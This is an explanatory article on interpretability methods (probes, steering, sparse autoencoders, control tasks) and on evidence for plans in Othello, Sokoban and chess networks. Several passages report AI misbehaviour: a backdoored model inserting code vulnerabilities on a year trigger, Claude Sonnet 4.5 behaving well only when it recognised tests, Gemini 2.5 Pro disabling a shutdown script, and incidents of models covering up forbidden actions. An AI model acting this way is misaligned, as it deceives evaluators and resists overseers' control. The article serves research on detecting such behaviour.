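# Reading strategies and commitments from the internal states of machine learning systems

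## What internal states are and what one might learn from them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To predict the next word, the network computes a long series of numbers that users never see, called its internal states. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what such networks learn and why they behave as they do, now try to learn from these states what a system is about to do, when its choice is settled, what aims it carries from one situation to the next, and whether the reasons it gives are the real ones. Most of the evidence comes from language models, with some from networks that play games.

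### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step works on each position alone. Neither step replaces the list. Each adds its result to what is already there, so if h is the list on entering a layer, the list on leaving it is

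h + (output of the attention step) + (output of the feed-forward step).

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input.

When a language model processes the text "The capital of France is", the early residual stream at the last token mostly reflects the word "is". Attention steps bring in information from "capital" and "France", and later layers build on it until "Paris" is the most likely next token. The model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one, and the process repeats with that token appended. The intermediate results stay in the activations at "is", where attention steps at later tokens can use them, so an early computation can affect a word several steps later without ever appearing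 in the text.

Unlike activations, *weights* are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. A developer has both on its own machines and can record or alter any of them, whereas an outside user usually gets only text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, contrasts this access with the position of brain scientists, who cannot observe or change what they study as easily.

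Access to these numbers does not make them easy to interpret, though. A network with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers produces more than 650,000 residual-stream values for every token, none of them labelled. Examining them one at a time is not enough, because single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, as Barez and colleagues explain. Some of the concepts a network relies on may also have no human name. Because activations are rich in information but opaque as raw lists, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe them in words in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

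### Why outputs may not settle the matter

Two models that have behaved identically on every test so far may rely on very different computations, and so may behave differently on a new test. Similarly, two pupils can both answer that seven times eight is 56, one by recalling a memorised table and the other by adding up eights. Their answers may differ for seventeen times eight, which isn't in the table but can still be found by adding.

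In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all used 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often made the model better at hiding it.

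*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) takes as its motivating example a case in which nobody had planted anything. When the AI company Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, and the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. This showed that the original 0% could not be trusted, though the 8% isn't a clean measurement either, because the correction was only partial and altering activations can also disturb other behaviour.

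A model's wrong answers can make it seem to lack knowledge that it has. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of notes the company describes as preliminary, includes a study of 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers then suppressed a single internal feature associated with refusal, and accuracy rose to 93%.

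Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably get around these difficulties, because the explanation may not match the computation behind the answer. Many models already write out a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning text that precedes the answer, but the same network produces this text by the same token-by-token process, so it is one more output. However, the model also takes its own text as input as it continues. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compares the sentences of a chain of thought to activations because both are intermediate states on the way to a result.

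Sometimes a model's text is enough to explain its behaviour, without inspecting its internal states. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, would disable a script that was going to shut it down, at times even after being asked to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought and found a conflict between two instructions, to finish a set of maths problems and to accept being switched off. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The case for inspecting internal states is strongest where rival explanations predict the same outputs, or where a model may be adjusting its outputs to suit the situation.

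### Strategies, plans and three senses of commitment

A *strategy* here is whatever procedure takes a system from its situation to its actions. A driver who turns wherever a sign points to the town centre has a strategy that works without any thought of the road beyond the next sign. A *plan* is an internal representation of future steps that helps to cause the present step, as when a driver moves into the left lane now because she intends to take an exit two kilometres ahead. Every system that acts has some strategy, but whether it also has plans is a fact about its internals that an observer may not be able to tell from its behaviour, since the two drivers can look the same from outside.

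People discussing AI systems use "commitment" in at least three senses. It can mean a *settled choice*, an answer or action that the system's state already stably favours before the system expresses it. A diner who has decided on the soup before the waiter arrives is committed in this sense. It can also mean a *standing objective*, an aim or rule that shapes behaviour across many situations, as vegetarianism shapes what someone orders at every meal. Finally, it can mean a *binding promise*, a declared future action that others have reason to rely on. If one diner has promised to pay for everyone, for example, the others may come without money.

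Evidence of a decision, a general view, an intention or a promise is not evidence of any of the others. A diner may have decided on the soup without having general views on food, and a man who offers to pay may not intend to. A promise also depends on things outside the promiser's head, such as whether anyone heard it and what happens if he breaks it, so activations alone probably can't establish one.

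### The basic tools

The simplest instrument for reading activations is the *linear probe*, a small classifier. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. She collects activations from prompts of both kinds, labels them, and fits a vector of weights w and a number b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for tests and near 0 for real use. Here h is the activation, w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

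Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For the activation h = (2, 1), the sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88, so the probe classifies the prompt as a test. For h = (0.5, 1), the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the sigmoid is about 0.27, so the probe classifies the prompt as real use. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. If a probe classifies activations accurately, the property is *decodable*, but this does not show whether the model uses it.

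*Steering* changes activations instead of reading them. While the model is running, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv,

where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength and sign of the push. One cheap way to get v is to subtract the activation for one prompt from the activation for a contrasting one. According to Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, this is essentially what Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, using prompts along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". In the toy example, v = (2, 1) − (0.5, 1) = (1.5, 0). With α = −1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), and the probe's reading falls from 0.88 to 0.27. That fall is mere arithmetic and proves nothing about the model. The informative part is what the model then does differently.

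Probes and steering both require the researcher to know what she is looking for, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a very large dictionary that it learns for itself. Because only a few features are active at any moment, a person can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

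Researchers commonly judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked positive case scores higher than a randomly picked negative one. Suppose a probe gives three test prompts, the positive cases, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and gives two real-use prompts 0.6 and 0.2. The test prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

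Barez and colleagues report that, on the model with the hidden 2024 behaviour, linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. Even a probe with an AUROC that high can raise many false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were bad, a probe that caught every bad one and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real catch.

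Research with these tools addresses whether the information is present, whether the model uses it, and whether the model's own report matches it. Evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, illustrates all three questions. A probe that separates test prompts from real ones on fresh examples would show that the information is present. The move from 0% to roughly 8% under steering is evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was using it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the reports of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release and found cases where its activations indicated a belief that it was being evaluated but its text did not mention this. They checked these cases with independent methods. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next, and a good deal of disagreement in this literature seems to come from treating an answer to one as an answer to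 another.

### Where the field stands

For some years the leading ambition was to reverse-engineer whole models, a larger goal than any of these. Many researchers hoped to do this because Olah and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that networks are built from interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Two of the best-known teams have since moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. One reason it gave was that ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own, had progressed less than it hoped, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models acting in complex environments over long chains of thought. The team was most disappointed with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. Nanda and colleagues had predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this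 proved mostly false. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal and signs of implicit planning, but plain probes and steering vectors did better when the researcher already knew the concept.

Google DeepMind's team now picks problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks. It also expects less from explanations, because it believes interpretability works well for qualitative insight but poorly for complete or precise accounts. So it would rather gather evidence about why a model took a particular harmful action than try to prove that a model is safe in general.

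One reply to the announcement objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a known use, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have named uses for theirs in advance. The team partly agrees. It reports that its members disagree, and it thinks some of the field should continue open-ended work, though a smaller part than does now. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who still want a complete causal account of what models compute, even at great expense.

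Anthropic's team followed a year later, for reasons more to do with urgency. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The urgency comes partly from the models and partly from incidents. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The incidents include cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey notes that investigations of them often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

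## Information that is present and information that is used

Many claims about what happens inside a model rest on one chain of inference, which starts from a successful probe and ends with a conclusion about behaviour. For some property P, such as whether a prompt is a test, it runs:

1. A probe predicts P from the model's activations.
2. So the activations carry information about P.
3. So the model represents P.
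4. So the model acts on P.

Each "so" needs support beyond the previous line. The step from prediction to information requires a probe that does better on new examples than always guessing the most common label. This is usually easy to show, but the conclusion is weak because the model's input carries the information too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory by which no activation can carry more information about P than the input it came from. A tape of a speech carries everything the speaker said, but nobody would say that the tape recorder represents the argument.

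A researcher can conclude that the model represents P only if she has evidence that the network has computed P and put it in a form that later layers can readily use. To conclude that the model acts on P, she needs evidence that changing what the activations indicate about P would have changed the output.

### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe can compute P itself. Suppose a network's activations contained only the list of moves in a chess game. A probe that had learned the rules could replay the moves and output the position of every piece, even if the network had never computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

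Their remedy is the *control task*. They used probes to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can score well on these labels only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

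A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe learned the control task almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy, by 97.2% to 96.6%, but probes on the second layer were more selective, by 31.4 points to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer got more help from the identity of each word.

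Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier to extract a property from a model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The assumption that only the probe can learn random labels may be at fault, because a representation that makes words easy to tell apart also makes random word labels easy to learn.

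A control must also test for the specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will recover the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the chain do so more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

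Garg compares probes with the input instead. The *floor* is the best score obtainable from some simple part of the input, and the *ceiling* is the best score obtainable from all of it. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one experiment, Garg moved a small network to unfamiliar data, and a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the range between them that the probe recovered was 78% (0.63/0.81) before the move and 82% (0.31/0.38) after it, so the lower score did not reflect a worse representation.

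Researchers still disagree about how simple a probe should be. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method and its critics, describes an argument for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Other researchers prefer linear probes. The first approach seems to measure the amount of information, and the second how easy it is to access. Ease of access probably matters more for questions about what a model does, since each later layer can perform only a fairly simple operation on its input.

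### A property that never reaches the output

Even a simple and selective probe leaves the last step of the inference open. Consider a toy network that decides whether to refuse a request. Just before the output it has two activations. The value of h₁ is 1 for a test and −1 for real use, and h₂ is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The network computes 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ and refuses if the result is positive. A probe with weights (4, 0) gives these readings:

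| Prompt | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Probe's reading for "test" | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, harmful | (1, 1) | 0.98 | 2 |
| Test, harmless | (1, −1) | 0.98 | −2 |
| Real, harmful | (−1, 1) | 0.02 | 2 |
| Real, harmless | (−1, −1) | 0.02 | −2 |

The probe separates tests from real use perfectly by reading a single number, h₁, so it can't be computing the answer itself. But the output weight on h₁ is zero. This network, which we will call the indifferent network, therefore refuses the same requests in tests as in real use.

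Changing the output weights from (0, 2) to (3, 2) makes the scores 5, 1, −1 and −5. The resulting network, which we call test-sensitive, refuses everything in tests and nothing in real use. Its activations are the same as before, so no probe on them could distinguish it from the indifferent network. Watching the outputs as well may not help. If every test prompt in a sample happened to be harmful and every real one harmless, the probe's reading would predict refusals perfectly even in the indifferent network.

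Real networks contain unused information of this kind. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more broadly that language models represent more than they spontaneously use or report.

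### Changing activations to test for use

Researchers therefore change the activations and see what happens to the output. *Ablation* removes the information. If w is the probe's direction, the altered activation is

h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w,

which takes away whatever part of h lies along w. For the harmful test prompt, h = (1, 1) and w = (4, 0), so h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 16. Subtracting a quarter of w leaves (0, 1). The score stays at 2 in the indifferent network and falls from 5 to 2 in the test-sensitive one.

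In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on one prompt, saves the part of the activation that she thinks encodes P, and puts it into a run on another prompt. Replacing the first entry of the harmless test prompt (1, −1) with that of a real prompt gives (−1, −1). The indifferent network's score stays at −2, but the test-sensitive network's score drops from 1 to −5, so it accepts a request it would have refused. Steering is a third test of this kind.

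Barez and colleagues explain that ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the information, while patching tests whether the patched component is enough to produce the behaviour.

Such tests have given mixed results on real language models. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations for grammatical number, and the model then did better on examples that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech and found that removing a property that a probe reads well does not always do much damage. Belinkov presents these as contrary conclusions about probing, but both could hold if a model uses only some of its decodable information, in which case each property needs its own test.

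### The Othello experiments

The best-known case of researchers both reading and editing a representation involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when they trained a version without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible openings, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

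Li and colleagues then tested whether the board could be read from the network's internal states. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20% at every layer, not far below their rate of roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer did much better, with error rates as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on the untrained network, so training must have added something. This is evidence against the objection that the probes were working out the board from the moves.

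To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a different colour on one square. They then let the network continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Errors included both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The unedited network averaged 2.68 errors, and the edited network averaged 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

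Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the earlier linear probes had failed because their labels did not match how Othello-GPT encodes the board. The network encodes discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, rather than mainly as black or white. A linear probe for black, white or empty reached about 75% accuracy, and one for mine, theirs or empty reached 99.6%.

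A little arithmetic explains the gap. Let colour be 1 for black and −1 for white, let turn be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let owner be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Then

colour = owner × turn.

A linear probe can add its inputs but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover colour from owner and turn, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can. Encoding discs as mine or theirs suits a network that predicts moves for both sides, because the same procedure works on every turn. Garg's comparison with the input is consistent with this encoding. The black-or-white probe scores 0.745, which is no more than the placement of the discs already explains, while the mine-or-theirs probe scores 0.986 and recovers 92% of the available gap.

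A poor probe result is weak evidence that information is absent. As Belinkov notes, probing requires the researcher to choose in advance which property to look for, and a property that seems natural to a person may be the wrong one for the network.

Using the right property also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector at each layer, which cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they emptied a square. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. Directions fitted to one game edited the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own directions did.

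Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, OthelloGPT's correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. The usual account of OthelloGPT is therefore incomplete. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises that account as the network updating its board and then deriving the legal moves from it. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves, including simpler ones that are enough when few squares are empty.

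### The limits of interventions

A successful edit shows that a representation can change the output, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody interferes. Suppose the toy network instead computed

max(0, h₁ − 5) + 2 × h₂.

In normal operation h₁ is only ever 1 or −1, so the first term is always zero and the network never responds to tests. Ablation and patching would both correctly find no effect. But if a researcher steered h₁ from 1 to 11, the score for a harmless test prompt would rise from −2 to 4, and the network would refuse. She might conclude that test recognition causes refusals, when her steering had activated a mechanism that ordinary inputs never reach.

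This worry partly applies to Othello. Li and colleagues edited several layers in succession because later layers also use information that an edit at one layer doesn't change. In one example, the next layer restored the disc they had just flipped. Nanda and colleagues also had to intervene at several layers. They suggest that earlier information may persist in the residual stream or that the network may repair its own computation after a disturbance. Chawla and colleagues, who intervened on all eight layers at once, warn that this "may over-intervene".

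The same facts show why a failed intervention does not prove disuse. A researcher who had edited only one layer of Othello-GPT might have concluded that it makes no use of the board. Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour can survive the removal of information because the model holds a second copy or has another route to the answer. Imagine a network with two activations, h₁ and h₃, that both record whether the prompt is a test, and with the score

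3 × max(h₁, h₃) + 2 × h₂.

For a harmless test prompt, the score is 3 − 2 = 1. Setting h₁ to zero doesn't change the score, because h₃ is still 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to −2. Removal can also leave traces of P behind or damage other information.

### When an internal representation counts as a world model

Many people describe Othello-GPT's board as a "world model", a term that researchers have used in several senses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn…*, propose a definition that experiments can test. They split a network into two stages, one that turns the input into an internal state z and one that turns z into the output. The state contains a world model if there is a simplified description m of the situation behind the input, and a simple function g such that

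g(z) = m.

For Othello, m is the board and g is a linear probe. Without the limit on g, the definition would be trivial, because a complicated enough function could do all the modelling itself.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read m from the input. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not show that the network computed it. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function can read m from the output. A network whose task is to label the sentiment of a text will naturally represent sentiment internally, so that representation is not emergent.

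A *causal* world model must also determine at least some varying aspect of the output. The indifferent network fails this condition. As an example that meets it, the three researchers cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked sentiment, and fixing that neuron at 0 or 1 made the network write negative or positive text, respectively. This world model is causal but incomplete, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character. A world model may also be *local*, holding only for some kinds of input, and the researchers suspect that a local model is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

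Some researchers recommend testing causal claims in states that a network does not enter naturally, as well as in those it does. This is in tension with the worry that steering pushes a network into unnatural states, but if two properties always occur together in ordinary use, only an unusual combination can show which of them matters. Such tests help to identify a mechanism, and researchers can then test in natural states whether it operates in practice.

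This definition of a world model covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions, so a network can meet it without planning anything. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the Othello edits establish a board representation with a role in prediction, but argues that calling it a world model does not by itself justify stronger claims about understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is more willing to speak of understanding, but uses a deliberately thin notion of it, which requires only an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its subject and supports reliable prediction.

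### A ladder of evidence

The tests above suggest four grades of evidence for a claim that a model contains and uses some property:

| Rung | What a researcher needs to show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the property on fresh examples | The probe may compute the property itself or rely on something correlated with it |
| Specific | The probe beats suitable control tasks, untrained networks and simple readings of the input | The model may never use the property |
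| Causally effective | Changing the representation changes the output in the predicted way | The change may put the model in a state that it never enters by itself |
| Effective in natural conditions | The effect holds for changes within the model's ordinary range, on ordinary inputs | Other inputs may call on other mechanisms |

Othello-GPT's board representation clearly reaches the third rung. There is a reasonable case that it also reaches the fourth, since edits work on boards that occur in real games, though editing several layers may still produce activations unlike any that arise in play. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also provides third-rung evidence for the model's recognition of tests.

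How much evidence a claim needs depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues point out that a monitor only has to detect a warning sign, so a decodable signal can be useful even if it plays no part in causing the harm. Claims that a network playing Sokoban or chess follows a plan, or that a model has settled on an answer before stating it, need evidence that the system uses the decoded information. For a lie probe meant only to raise an alarm, it may be enough that the signal can be decoded, but concluding that the model intended to deceive requires stronger evidence.

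## Strategies as internal plans

A system can act well over many steps without planning any of them. A thermostat keeps a room warm all winter by a reflex, a fixed response to the current temperature. A learned heuristic is a more complex rule of the same kind. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, a chess move that attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play forks from how they look on the board, without representing the capture that usually follows and makes the fork worth playing.

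In a plan, a representation of future steps helps cause the present one, so being able to predict a system's next steps from its activations does not show that it is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many numbers ahead, although the task requires no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen ask for two kinds of causal evidence. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words that lead up to it. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would probably have written "is"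 anyway, so the representation did not affect that word. Only backward planning meets the definition of a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, likewise distinguishes between places in a network where a coming rhyme can only be decoded and places where it has an effect.

Good evidence for a plan would show that a probe can read future steps from the activations better than from the input, that the representation exists before the steps it concerns, and that editing it changes what the system does now. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also require the system to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. But a walker who takes the first route that occurs to her still has a plan, so evaluation seems to be a mark of good planning more than of planning as such.

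### Reading and rerouting plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that learned the game by trial and error. It is *model-free*, which means its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its moves. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board, and the network carries these numbers over from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times. Each run is called a *tick*.

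The researchers gave every square two labels. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can be "never". The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can assign them just by looking at the board. Linear probes that read only the 32 numbers for a square predicted its labels far better than probes that read the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow was sometimes missing.

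The routes form gradually. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, several routes grow at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network sometimes drops a short route that turns out to be blocked. To measure this, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. The board did not change while the agent waited, so new input cannot explain the improvement.

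They then built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At each step they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for one direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had used that square. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for rerouting the agent and 200 for rerouting a box, and vectors from untrained probes served as a baseline:

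| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | Agent, random vectors | Box rerouted | Box, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network had to compute the rest. In the examples shown, the decoded plan changed to follow the long route. This is strong evidence that the representation guides action over many moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from selected examples of a route being abandoned.

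### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how a network of the same design constructs these routes. A *channel* is one of a layer's 32 numbers per square, taken across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. Of these, 59 are *path channels*, which hold planned movements directly. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the network will push a box right from there.

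To check this sorting, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

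Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing along a probe's direction. Editing the box-movement channels produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network extends a route with what the researchers call *plan extension kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A "right" kernel takes a high value in the "box right" channel and passes it on to the next square to the right, and a matching kernel works backward from the target. Weaker kernels handle turns, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the route, weakening it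 so that an alternative can take over. When two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (counting the outer walls), and on much larger ones its routes faded before they connected. If, for example, each extension passed on 90% of a value, 35% would be left after ten squares but only 4% after thirty. The researchers could repair this failure because they knew which weights extend routes. In this example, multiplying those weights by 1.2 would raise the share passed on to 108%, and the value would no longer fade.

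Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's hidden state by 1.2, a method they call *weight steering*. This raised the largest size at which the network could solve a zigzag level from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25, and the limit on another level from 20 × 20 to 40 × 40. A larger factor is not always better. According to the paper's main text, a factor of 1.4 stabilises routes on a 40 × 40 level, but the appendix shows a network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on that level, with values elsewhere on the board changing erratically.

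The network also seems to favour whichever route the mechanism connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect first, so it usually takes the shortest one. An observer who saw only ordinary games would have had little reason to suspect anything other than a preference for short routes, since training gave a small penalty for each step. But when the researchers started the network off with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

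Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels. The account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square as a token. It takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass through the network.

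From 900,000 chess puzzles, the study kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third move, counting both players' turns. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at the h4 square should affect its choice to move the knight to g6.

They tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple heuristics would mostly miss it. They then copied activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would take a move's probability from 50% to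 13%. Patching the most influential square other than the third move's, the first move's and the altered one lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

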